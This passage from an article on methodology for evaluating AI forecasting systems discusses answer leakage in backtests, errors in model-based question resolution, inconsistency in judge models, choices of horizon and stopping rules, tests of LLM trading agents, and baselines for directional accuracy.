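Clear criteria don't help if the choice of question reveals the answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues imagine an evaluator using that question in a 2025 backtest. The queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 nobody could have confirmed a "yes". A system that has the test date can therefore answer "no" without any information about her health.

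If an event could occur at any time before a distant deadline, a question about whether it will happen can resolve early only as "yes". For example, one dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 includes a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. Its inclusion reveals that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In a second dataset, at least 10% were trivial for the same kind of reason.

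These shares are large enough to matter. Suppose a system would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.20 on such questions, but scores 0 by deducing the answers. Its overall score then improves by about 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second. By comparison, the two best models in the test by Bosse and colleagues were only 0.015 apart.

Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if the evaluator could verify every possible answer by the time of grading. If the question has a deadline, the evaluator should check that the deadline has passed, not just that the question has closed, because a "yes" can close a question early. This rule leaves fewer questions.

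Filters that depend on the outcome can bias a test more subtly. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a backtest from Polymarket questions and removed those they considered too easy because the market had given a high probability to the outcome that later happened. They dropped a question if the market had been about 95% sure and right, but could keep it if the market had been equally sure and wrong. This makes the market look worse than it was and rewards systems that doubt near-certainties. Filtering on the market's highest probability, whichever outcome it belonged to, would have avoided the bias. The market still beat all 12 models, so that result doesn't depend on the filter.

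Writing questions from later news is another way to give answers away, because the news mostly reports things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Even simple classification programs exceeded 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in that dataset, even though its creators had tried to balance it by adding altered questions with the opposite answer. Wang and colleagues describe a cruder leak in another dataset, where over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing.

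For their own benchmark, Wang and colleagues looked for scheduled releases in calendars published before the forecast date and used a fixed rule to calculate each threshold from earlier values. They acknowledge that the writers of some questions in the benchmark's first release could see the outcomes.

### Errors in resolving questions

Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolve their 1,499 questions, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 deciding when the three disagreed. An expert who checked 100 of the answers took an average of 13 minutes on each, so resolving the full set by hand would have taken about 325 hours. The expert found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the models should have annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

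The hardest questions were about events that might have happened without making the news. One asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini copies got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Errors like this favor forecasting systems that lean toward "no".

Weaker models are less accurate. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three small or older models vote on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and they reached 83.4% accuracy. Letting them debate lowered this to about 76%, because confident models that were wrong persuaded models that were right. But on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, accuracy was 97.9%, which implies about 71% on the rest. An evaluator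 could therefore accept the answers given unanimously and with high confidence, and send the others to a person. For comparison, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the accuracy of human-proposed answers in UMA's system at 98.2%, against 89.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

Discarding questions that are hard to resolve is simpler, but it changes which questions are in the test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a dataset whose creators dropped 2,095 of 4,763 generated questions, or 44%, because a model could not resolve them or gave a different answer from the original. This filtering made the remaining answers more reliable, but it may have left questions that are easier to forecast.

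Resolving a question incorrectly hurts confident forecasters most. If an event happened but the resolver says it didn't, the squared error of a 95% forecast rises by 0.90, compared with 0.40 for a 70% forecast. The log score, another scoring rule, can penalize the confident forecaster far more heavily.

### When a model judges whether a forecast came true

Some forecasts are in free text, so someone has to decide whether later events match them. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked systems to propose up to five research ideas for a field, then checked whether papers in the following months had pursued them. A test round counted as a hit if a judge model matched at least one idea to a paper. Two judge models graded the same forecasts across 624 rounds.

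| Forecasting system | Hit rate, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Hit rate, Qwen3.5-9B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, working from a summary of past papers | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.1, working from recent abstracts | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| A system trained for the task | 54.5% | 29.6% |

The trained system beats GPT-4.1 with recent abstracts under one judge and loses badly under the other. A technical fault explains part of the drop, since the Qwen judge returned no usable verdicts in 72 of the system's rounds. Counting all 72 as hits would raise its hit rate to only 41%, though partial failures in other rounds may explain some of the remaining gap. Human judges don't provide a firm standard either. In an earlier study, eight of them agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

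The same judge model can also give different verdicts when it judges the same material more than once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped in 13.6% of cases on average. This is enough to change the ranking of systems with similar scores. Before seeing outcomes, an evaluator should therefore fix the exact version of the judge model, its prompt and settings, the number of runs per question, and what happens when a run fails. A dated copy of these choices lets others check them later.

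The evaluator should also plan an audit, in which people grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Its results can correct the overall score, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops for estimating how often a model fails. In the simplest version, suppose that the judge reports a 60% hit rate, and the audit shows that it accepts 90% of real matches and 20% of false ones. The corrected hit rate is then

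(0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.57, or 57%.

The sample has to be large enough to narrow down the error rate. Bosse and colleagues had 100 questions checked, which took about 22 hours and still left a wide range of possible error rates. Checking four times as many would roughly halve that range.

Finally, the evaluator needs to decide who can challenge a verdict, by when and on what grounds, and who will rule on the challenge. Developers have little reason to challenge verdicts in their favor, so appeals alone would mostly correct errors that lowered their scores. To limit this bias, the evaluator could recheck one randomly chosen hit for every miss that a developer appeals, and apply any correction to every system that answered the question.

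## Fixing the horizon, the forecast date and the closing date

Even after an evaluator defines the outcome, the score depends on when systems forecast it, which period the test covers and when the evaluator stops counting.

### Forecasts made close to the outcome

Forecasts usually improve as the outcome approaches, because less can happen in the time left. Take the question of whether a share price will be higher in 30 trading days than it is today, and suppose that the price follows a random walk without drift. On the first day, nobody can do better than answer 50%. By day 27, the price has often moved so far that three more days are unlikely to reverse the change. The best possible forecaster's average Brier score is

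1/4 − arcsin(t) ÷ 2π

where t is the fraction of the 30 days that has passed. (This follows from Sheppard's theorem, like the earlier calculation for two horizons.) The score is 0.25 on the first day, 0.167 with 15 days left and 0.072 with three days left.

A benchmark's average therefore depends on its mix of horizons. If 80% of the forecasts come on the first day and 10% at each of the other two times, this ideal forecaster scores 0.224. If 80% come with three days left, the same forecaster scores 0.099. The share of questions that resolve "yes" can grow with the horizon, which also changes scores.

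*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Models forecast each question several times, with each new forecast made halfway between the previous one and the close, down to a minimum gap. If the minimum gap were three hours, a question first forecast 16 days before its close would get eight forecasts, at 16, eight, four, two and one days before the close, then at 12, six and three hours. Four of those come a day or less before the close. A question that opened one day before its close would get only four forecasts. A simple average over all forecasts would therefore give more weight to long-lived questions, unless the evaluator averaged within each question first.

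On Prophet Arena, the models' and the market's forecasts generally improved as resolution approached. Several of the best models had lower Brier scores than the market far from resolution, but the market was better near resolution because traders reacted faster to breaking news.

When one forecaster is better at early forecasts and another at late ones, the mix of horizons can decide which one wins. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on early forecasts and 0.12 on late ones, while the market scores 0.22 and 0.08 (lower is better). With equal numbers of each, the market wins with an average of 0.150 to the model's 0.160. If three-quarters of the forecasts are early, the model wins with 0.180 to the market's 0.185.

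Yang and colleagues excluded every forecast made within three hours of resolution. They gave all models the same search results, so they argue that forecasts from the last few hours would measure access to fresh news rather than reasoning. Sports made up 76% of the events, and traders can sometimes trade during a match, when they already know the score.

This is a sensible reason, but they say that the pattern in the scores motivated the filter, which means they chose it after seeing the scores. The filter also removed forecasts from the period in which the market did best. On the remaining forecasts, which covered 1,367 events, GPT-5 averaged 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. The difference is so small that a different cut-off might have reversed it.

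### One set moment or an average

The simplest rule is to score one forecast per question, made at a set time. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark where every system submits its forecasts by a deadline, and the evaluator compares them with the market price at that deadline. However, this rule gives no credit for updating well when news arrives.

Averaging scores over a question's life rewards good updating, but the evaluator has to decide how much each horizon counts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the weights should depend on the decision the forecast informs. People can wait until the last minute to decide whether to take an umbrella, but the organizers of an outdoor event need a rain forecast much earlier.

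They also trained a statistical model to make forecasts that changed less from one update to the next. Its squared error was 3.9% higher than with standard training at one step ahead, but about 6% lower at nine to 12 steps ahead. Which version is more accurate overall depends on how much weight each horizon gets, so an evaluator who sets the weights after seeing the results can choose the winner.

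The evaluator should set the forecast date by counting forward from the day a question opens. A rule such as "score the forecast made seven days before resolution" uses the outcome to choose the date. Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign by December 31. If she resigns on March 10, the rule selects the forecast from March 3, when her resignation may still have been hard to predict. If she stays, it selects the forecast from December 24, when almost anybody would have said "no".

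### The test period

Systems that trade stocks show how much a short test can mislead. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list published tests of language-model traders that lasted as little as three months and covered as few as three stocks. They built a testing framework, FINSABER, and used it to retest two systems with public code, FinMem and FinAgent. Both systems use prices and news to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock.

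Li and colleagues first repeated an earlier six-month test on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. They then extended it to 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each stock's data allowed. But these four companies are famous because their shares did well, so a test limited to them favors any strategy that buys. So in the final stage they chose new stocks every year by a fixed rule, such as picking five at random, from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later left the stock market.

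The table gives Sharpe ratios. A Sharpe ratio is the return above a safe interest rate divided by the volatility of the returns, and a higher ratio is better. "Buy and hold" means buying the stock at the start and keeping it.

| Test | FinMem | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, six months, as first published | 2.68 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, same six months, rerun with GPT-4o | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Tesla, extended period | 0.64 | 0.63 |
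| Netflix, six months, as first published | 2.02 | 1.33 |
| Netflix, same six months, rerun with GPT-4o | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Netflix, extended period | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Five random stocks a year, 2004–2024 | −0.25 | 0.32 |
| Five recent risers a year, 2004–2024 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

FinMem lost its large advantage on Tesla over the longer period and did worse than buy and hold on the wider sets of stocks. FinAgent also did worse than buy and hold on the wider sets, with ratios of 0.09 on the random stocks and 0.10 on the recent risers. Any leakage from training data should have helped both systems.

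The length of the test doesn't explain the whole decline. For Tesla, most of the decline appeared when Li and colleagues reran the same six months. Their rerun was not an exact copy, because the earlier papers had left out details such as trading fees. The choice of metric also mattered. On the recent risers, FinAgent had a higher average annual return than buy and hold, 14.0% against 9.9%, despite its lower Sharpe ratio.

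Li and colleagues also report that adding two months turned FinMem's 23.3% gain on Microsoft into a 22.0% loss. The extra months can't be the only cause, because going from that gain to that loss would take a 37% drop, and the largest drop during the longer test was 29%. The second result comes from a different paper's run of FinMem, so the two results differ in both the run and the length of the test.

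A long period also includes different market conditions. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, buy and hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61 and FinMem had −0.19. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28 and −0.97. But the index fell that far in only one calendar year of the period, 2008 (2022 just missed the threshold), so even a 20-year test provides little evidence about crashes.

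Dividing the same period into overlapping windows adds little evidence. For the four famous stocks, Li and colleagues used two-year windows that started one year apart, so each window shared half its days with the next. Twenty years of data contain 19 of these windows. If returns in different years are independent, neighboring windows have a correlation of 0.5, and the 19 windows are worth

19² ÷ (19 + 2 × 18 × 0.5) = 361 ÷ 37 = 9.8

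independent ones. For the wider sets of stocks, they used one-year windows that didn't overlap.

Daily forecasts with a long horizon overlap much more. Suppose a system predicts every day whether a price will rise over the next 20 trading days. A year of 250 trading days contains 231 of these forecasts, but only 12 periods that don't overlap. If the system makes the same call for weeks at a time, a margin of error calculated as if the forecasts were independent will be about four times too small.

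### When to stop

On a live leaderboard, it is tempting to check the scores every week and announce a winner as soon as the difference is statistically significant. Suppose that two systems are equally good, and the evaluator runs a 5% test after 100 questions and again after 200. Each test has a 5% chance of naming a false winner. The tests share 100 questions, so they sometimes go wrong together, which happens 1.7% of the time. The chance that at least one goes wrong is

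5% + 5% − 1.7% = 8.3%.

The chance keeps growing with the number of checks:

| Equally spaced checks | Chance of announcing a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

An evaluator who checks weekly for a year will name a false winner about a third of the time. Having more questions between checks doesn't lower that rate. In a simulation in Henzi and Ziegel's *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), a test with a nominal 5% error rate gave a false result 12% of the time when the evaluator could stop after 150, 300 or 450 of 600 forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel add that people can stop early like this without noticing, for example by trying a method on a small part of the data and continuing only if it looks promising.

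The simplest remedy is to set the closing date or the number of questions in advance and run the test once. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 resolved predictions for an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many, or 1,400. By the same rule, detecting the 0.003 gap between GPT-5 and the market on Prophet Arena would take more than 15,000. If the outcomes were related, the test would need even more predictions.

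An evaluator who sets a number of questions should count them when they are asked rather than when they resolve. The first 350 to resolve will include too many that closed early because the answer was "yes".

An evaluator who needs to be able to stop at any time, perhaps because each forecast is expensive, can use an e-value, which works like the winnings from a bet. Suppose the claim is that an old system is at least as good as a new one. A doubter starts with $1 and bets against the claim on one question after another, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to the doubter if the claim were true. If it is true, the doubter can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. So if the doubter reaches $20, the evaluator can reject the claim at the 5% level, no matter how many times they have checked the results.

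For example, the old system gives an event a 50% chance and the new one gives it 70%. The old system has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is below 60%, halfway between the two forecasts. If the doubter trusts the new system's 70%, Henzi and Ziegel's formula turns the $1 into

0.7 ÷ 0.6 = $1.17 if the event happens  
0.3 ÷ 0.4 = $0.75 if it doesn't.

At a true probability of 60%, the average is 0.6 × 1.17 + 0.4 × 0.75 = $1, so the bet is fair. At any lower probability, the doubter loses money on average. The doubter then stakes everything on the next question. If events like this happen 70% of the time, it typically takes about 140 questions to reach $20.

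An e-value lets the evaluator stop at any time, but with the same data it is less likely than an ordinary test to detect a real difference. In Henzi and Ziegel's study of rain forecasts at four airports, though, the two methods mostly led to the same conclusions. If systems forecast a week ahead every day, the forecasts overlap, so the evaluator has to keep seven separate bets, one for each day of the week, and average the winnings.

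Henzi and Ziegel's test also covers a narrower question than most leaderboards do. It starts from the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time, so rejecting that claim shows only that the other was sometimes better. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day. They developed e-values for testing which forecaster is better on average, and a running margin of error that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it.

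They applied these to forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight and from betting odds for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had the better Brier score, by 0.0006 to 0.0027, and a $1 bet against the claim that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good would have grown to $2,979.

Similar methods exist for calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that the classical tests are valid only if the evaluator fixes the evaluation period in advance. They provide e-values that avoid this restriction. None of these methods protects against a late choice of the start date, the metric or the questions.

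### What the plan should say about time

For a test with four-week questions, the lines on time could read:

The evaluator publishes 40 questions every Monday from January 4 to August 30, 2027, or 1,400 in total. Each question has a deadline 28 days after it opens. Every system forecasts by 12:00 UTC on the opening day, and again 14 and 21 days later if the question is still open. The evaluator records market prices and human forecasts at the same times for comparison. The main score uses only the opening-day forecasts, and the evaluator reports the later ones separately for each horizon. If a system misses the opening-day forecast, the evaluator enters 50%. If it misses a later one, its previous forecast stands. When calculating the margin of error, the evaluator counts questions about the same event as one observation. The evaluator calculates the main result once, on October 11, 2027,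 and does not extend the test. Until then, the evaluator labels the leaderboard "provisional" and does not announce a winner.

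## Grading calls of direction: up or down

Many forecasts state only whether something will rise or fall. Evaluators usually grade them by directional accuracy, and readers compare the result with 50%, the average score from random guessing with a fair coin. That comparison is fair only if rises and falls are about equally common, or if the forecaster predicts them about equally often. Otherwise a forecaster can beat 50% just by predicting the more common direction more often.

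Two other baselines are more useful. One is the score the forecaster would get on average if its calls were unrelated to the outcomes. The other is the score from making the same call every time, such as "always up" for share prices.

### What a 68% hit rate is worth

Suppose a system calls the direction of a share index in 200 separate periods. The index rises in 140 of them. The system says "up" 180 times and gets 136 calls right, a hit rate of 68%. A coin-tosser's score on 200 calls has a standard error of 3.5 points, so 68% is 5.1 standard errors above 50%. That looks like overwhelming evidence of skill until the calls are split up:

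| | Index rose | Index fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System said "up" | 128 | 52 | 180 |
| System said "down" | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The system caught 128 of the 140 rises (91.4%) but only 8 of the 60 falls (13.3%).

In 1981 the economist Robert Merton analyzed an investor who chooses between shares and safe government bills, using forecasts that state only which will do better. He proved that the forecasts are worthless to this investor if the hit rate in rises and the hit rate in falls add up to 100%. Forecasting without skill gives that total. Always saying "up" scores 100% in rises and 0% in falls, flipping a coin scores 50% in both, and saying "up" at random nine times in ten scores 90% and 10%. The hit rates of the system in the example add up to 104.8%, slightly more than the total for no skill.

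Roy Henriksson and Merton turned this idea into a test the same year. The test takes the totals in the table as given and calculates how many of the 20 "down" calls would coincide with falls by luck. Since 30% of the periods were falls, the average is six. The system got eight. The chance of getting eight or more by luck is 22%, the same as the chance of drawing at least eight marked cards when taking 20 from a pack of 200 that contains 60 marked ones.

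Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann's *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance* (1992) gives a version that works directly with the overall hit rate. Let h be the hit rate, u the share of "up" calls, r the share of rises and n the number of periods. If calls and outcomes are independent, the expected hit rate is

h₀ = u × r + (1 − u) × (1 − r).

The test statistic is the gap between the two rates divided by its standard error:

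S = (h − h₀) ÷ √(V(h) − V(h₀))

where

V(h) = h₀(1 − h₀) ÷ n  
V(h₀) = [(2r − 1)² u(1 − u) + (2u − 1)² r(1 − r)] ÷ n + 4ur(1 − u)(1 − r) ÷ n².

V(h) is the variance of the hit rate. The evaluator estimates h₀ from the same periods, so an unusually large number of rises tends to raise both h and h₀ for a forecaster who mostly says "up". Subtracting V(h₀) allows for the luck they share. In the example,

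h₀ = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66  
V(h) = 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200 = 0.001122  
V(h₀) = (0.4² × 0.09 + 0.8² × 0.21) ÷ 200 + 4 × 0.0189 ÷ 200² = 0.000746  
S = (0.68 − 0.66) ÷ √0.000376 = 1.03.

The hit rate is only 1.03 standard errors above the rate expected if the calls were independent of the outcomes, and a one-sided 5% test requires 1.64. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which gives a 15% chance of doing at least this well by luck. The exact card-drawing calculation gives 22%, which is the safer figure with only 20 "down" calls.

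The system also scores lower than "always up", which would have scored 70%. The two differ only on the 20 "down" calls, where the system was right 8 times and wrong 12 times. To beat "always up", a system has to be right on more than half of its "down" calls, which is a harder test than the one for independence.

A second system could have the same 68% hit rate and deserve more credit. Suppose it made 40 "down" calls in the same 200 periods and got 18 of them right. It would still have 136 hits and lose to "always up", but its S would be 2.32, which comfortably passes the 5% test. The index rose after 74% of its "up" calls and 55% of its "down" calls. That difference could help someone deciding how much to invest, but not someone who only backs the likelier direction, because a rise is the better bet after either call.

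The evaluator should choose the constant call (always "up" or always "down") in advance, for example by taking the more common direction in the years before the test. Otherwise the system is compared with a baseline that was chosen using the outcomes.

Publishing the four counts in the table lets anyone repeat these calculations. *When Reasoning Fails* (Sodha, 2025), which tests language models on Indian shares, lists the Pesaran–Timmermann test among its methods but doesn't report the test's results, so readers can't tell whether the models' calls were better than calls unrelated to the outcomes.

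### Where the test fails

If a forecaster always makes the same call, h equals h₀ and the standard error is zero. The test can't be run because the statistic is zero divided by zero. This is reasonable, since constant calls provide no evidence about whether the forecaster can tell rises from falls.

The formula is more misleading for forecasters who almost never change their call, because it still produces a number. If a system predicts "down" only twice in the 200 periods and is right both times, S is 2.18, and the bell curve gives a 1.5% chance of such luck. The actual chance that two random "down" calls both coincide with falls is 8.9%.

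The test also assumes that the periods are independent, but economies and markets can have long runs in one direction. Runs matter when the calls have them too, since a single lucky match between a run of "up" calls and a run of rises counts as many separate hits. Suppose that rises and falls are equally common, that calls and outcomes each repeat their previous direction 90% of the time, and that the two have nothing to do with each other. Neighboring periods in each series then have a correlation of 0.8, and the true variance exceeds the formula's by a factor of about

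(1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 4.6.

The true standard error is about 2.1 times the calculated one, so a forecaster without skill would pass the 5% test about 22% of the time. Daily forecasts with a 20-day horizon automatically create runs like this because the periods they cover overlap.

Pesaran and Timmermann addressed the problem in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multicategory Variables* (2009). For up-or-down calls, the evaluator can regress each outcome on the current call, earlier outcomes and earlier calls. The earlier values account for the runs, and the evaluator tests whether the current call still helps explain the outcome. The method also handles more than two categories. The evaluator should decide how many earlier periods to include before seeing the results.

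The 2009 method doesn't help when a system always calls the same direction. Neither version corrects for choosing the grading rule after seeing the outcomes, such as counting a call as right if it comes true at any of several horizons.

### High scores in rising markets

*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) examines a suspiciously good result from the author's own project. The project adapted TimesFM, a Google model pretrained on many kinds of numerical series, to share prices by training a small set of added parameters. An early version seemed to predict direction with about 80% accuracy, while later versions were closer to 50%. Cheung looked for an explanation of the 80% rather than trying to repair the later versions.

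The exact accuracy was 77.8%, from only about 45 test windows. That is 3.7 standard errors above 50%. But if 70% of the windows were rises, always predicting "up" would score 70%, and 77.8% is only 1.1 standard errors above that, before allowing for windows that overlap or stocks that move together.

Cheung recreated the original conditions on a larger set of stocks, training on data from 2014–2023 and testing on data from 2024–2026. The test used stocks that the adapted model had not trained on.

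| Horizon in trading days | Always up | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| 32 | 62.9% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 63.6% | 53.0% |
| 128 | 70.4% | 62.6% |

At 128 days, or about six months, the model's 62.6% accuracy is almost eight percentage points worse than saying "up" every time, though it is better than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

A stricter experiment tested the adapted model on three successive periods between 2020 and 2026, training it only on earlier data. Cheung ran it separately on the NASDAQ-100, which is heavy in technology companies, and on the broader S&P 500. The model's accuracy was close to that of "always up" at most horizons, and the margin of error for the difference included zero at every horizon. At 128 days it was 8.1 points worse on the NASDAQ stocks and 1.7 points worse on the S&P stocks. Its best result was 6.1 points better, for NASDAQ stocks at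 four days, and someone who chose the horizon and index after seeing the results could have reported only that figure.

Cheung makes no claim of statistical significance about direction at 128 days because too few windows could be used in the comparison. Cheung compared the model with "always up" using McNemar's test, which counts only discordant pairs, the windows where exactly one of the two forecasters was right. Since "always up" never predicts "down", these are the windows where the model predicted "down". In the three test periods there were 5, 5 and 20 of them for the S&P stocks, and 3, 10 and 10 for the NASDAQ stocks.

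With five discordant pairs, even the most lopsided result can't reach the 5% level. If both forecasters are equally good, the chance that all five favor the same one is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%.

With three pairs the figure is 25%. Ten pairs would have to split at least 9 to 1, and 20 pairs at least 15 to 5. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so even 20 pairs may provide far fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence. The model's shortfall at 128 days could therefore be bad luck, but the data don't support the original claim of skill.

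Cheung's stock lists also favor "always up". They contain the companies in each index at the end of the period, so companies that dropped out after doing badly are missing. A list of the members at each date would probably have had fewer rises.

The adaptation improved only the average error of the model's price forecasts. On the S&P stocks, the error fell from 16.31 to 15.15, compared with 15.56 for the naive forecast. On the NASDAQ stocks, it fell from 26.44 to 25.15, compared with 24.91 for the naive forecast. Cheung describes this as a tie with the naive forecast. Training a separate version for each industry, the one comparison Cheung had registered in advance, gave worse results. Directional accuracy on the S&P stocks at 128 days was 59.9%, compared with 64.1% for the shared version and 65.8% for "always up".

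Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report an even higher score in *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*. They combined a neural network that processes sequences of past prices and volumes with a model built from decision trees, and tested the combination on 14 large US companies. Its accuracy reached 97.6% at a horizon of 365 trading days, nearly a year and a half.

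| Horizon in trading days | Hybrid model | Always positive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% |
| 252 (one year) | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% |

The model lost to the naive rule at every horizon. Mostafa and colleagues report this comparison and conclude that directional accuracy isn't evidence of skill here. Their abstract still recommends the margin over the base rate at short horizons as the more informative signal, even though the model's accuracy at those horizons was below the base rate.

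The 97.6% figure is also based on few independent outcomes. The test used the last 15% of each company's data from 2010 to mid-2016, which is roughly one year of starting dates. Any two 365-day windows for the same company therefore overlapped, usually by a lot.

### Headlines and share prices

Language models can use news, as well as past prices, to make forecasts. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) showed GPT-4 headlines about US companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price, with "uncertain" as a third option. The 2025 version of the study covers 4,123 companies and about 159,000 headline observations from October 2021 to May 2024, all from after the model's training data ended.

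In one study, researchers formed an imaginary portfolio each day that bought shares in companies with good news and bet against those with bad news. They counted a day as a hit if the whole portfolio made money.

| Price change | News from outside trading hours | News during trading hours |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reaction | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| Later drift | 58.1% | 54.7% |

The figure of about 90% in the study's abstract is the share of days on which a portfolio made a profit from the initial reaction to news. It is easy to misread as the chance that GPT-4 is right about a given stock. Lopez-Lira and Tang counted days to give each day equal weight and to measure whether the combined signal pointed the right way. For overnight news, the portfolio held an average of 69 companies with good news and 20 with bad news. Much of the luck in individual stocks cancels out across that many stocks, so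 a modest edge on each can produce a profit on most days.

Their averages allow a rough estimate of the hit rate for one stock. In the initial reaction to overnight news, companies with good news gained 1.27% on average and those with bad news lost 1.79%. Weighted by the number of companies, the average move in the predicted direction was 1.39%. The portfolio's average gain was 3.06%. For a bell curve, a 93.3% chance of a gain means that the average is 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the portfolio's standard deviation was about

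3.06 ÷ 1.5 = 2.0%.

If the stocks moved independently and were equally volatile, the standard deviation for one stock would be

2.0 ÷ √(1/69 + 1/20) = 8.0%.

If stocks move an average of 1.39% in the predicted direction, with a standard deviation of 8.0%, about 57% of them move the predicted way. The true rate could well be higher, because stocks don't move independently and a few huge moves inflate the standard deviation. But a forecaster can be right on 93% of days without being right on anywhere near 93% of stocks.

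The same calculation for the later drift gives about 51%. In September 2024 slides with the same title, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2024) report that GPT-4's score explained about 0.1% of the variation in individual stocks' next-day returns, which also implies a hit rate of about 51% if the scores and returns both follow a bell curve. Lopez-Lira gave Fortune (2023) the same figure for the accuracy of any individual prompt, but he was describing the first version of the study, so it isn't directly comparable with the later results.

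The choice of price change matters as much as the unit. For overnight news, the initial reaction runs from the previous day's close to the next morning's opening, so a trader would have to trade before the headline came out to profit from it. For news during the day, the reaction also starts at the previous close and ends 15 minutes after the release, so it can include price moves from hours before the headline. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that nobody could trade on these reactions without early access to the news. The 93% measures how well GPT-4 understands what a headline means for a company, not how well it forecasts where the price will go next.

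A model can predict the initial reaction well and the drift poorly. FinBERT, a much smaller model trained on financial text, had a hit rate of 90% for the initial reaction and 48% for the drift, although it gave a direction for only a quarter of the overnight news. GPT-4's 58.1% for the drift is more impressive than it looks, because over 670 trading days it is 4.2 standard errors above 50%. The 50% baseline is fairly good here because a general rise in the market helps the purchases but hurts the bets against companies. The strategy gained an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, but it was unprofitable with costs of 0.20% for each purchase and sale.

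### Changes too small to count

Up-or-down grading needs a rule for outcomes that hardly move. An evaluator may set a dead band, a range around zero in which a change counts as "flat". The width of the band is a threshold, and the treatment of flat outcomes is a separate choice. Suppose daily price changes follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, and a coin-tosser calls each day "up" or "down":

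| Dead band | Flat days | Accuracy if flat days are dropped | If they count as wrong | If they count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10% | 8% | 50% | 46% | 54% |
| ±0.25% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| ±0.50% | 38% | 50% | 31% | 69% |

Counting a flat day as right, on the grounds that the forecaster was "not really wrong", gives a coin-tosser a score of 69% when the band is ±0.50%. Dropping flat days doesn't raise a coin-tosser's score on average, but an evaluator who tries several band widths after seeing the outcomes can pick one that happens to remove more misses than hits.

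Even without a dead band, some changes are exactly zero. In the earlier unemployment example, the revised rate was 4.3% in both May and August, so forecasts of a rise and forecasts of a fall were both wrong. If the question is "Will the rate rise?", no change counts as a "no". If the question is "Will the rate rise or fall?", the evaluator needs a third category or a rule for withdrawing the question.

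With three categories, the expected score for independent calls is the sum of the products of the shares. If outcomes are 50% up, 20% flat and 30% down, and the forecaster calls them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, the yardstick is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.41, or 41%.

A sensible width for the flat band is the smallest change that would affect someone's decision, such as the cost of a trade. The evaluator could also set it from the volatility of earlier data. The plan should state the width, whether a change exactly on the boundary counts as flat, and how to score flat outcomes. It should also say how to score forecasts that give no direction, as FinBERT's did for three-quarters of the overnight news. Reporting accuracy together with the share of questions answered prevents a system from looking good by answering only the easy ones.

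### When the sign is enough

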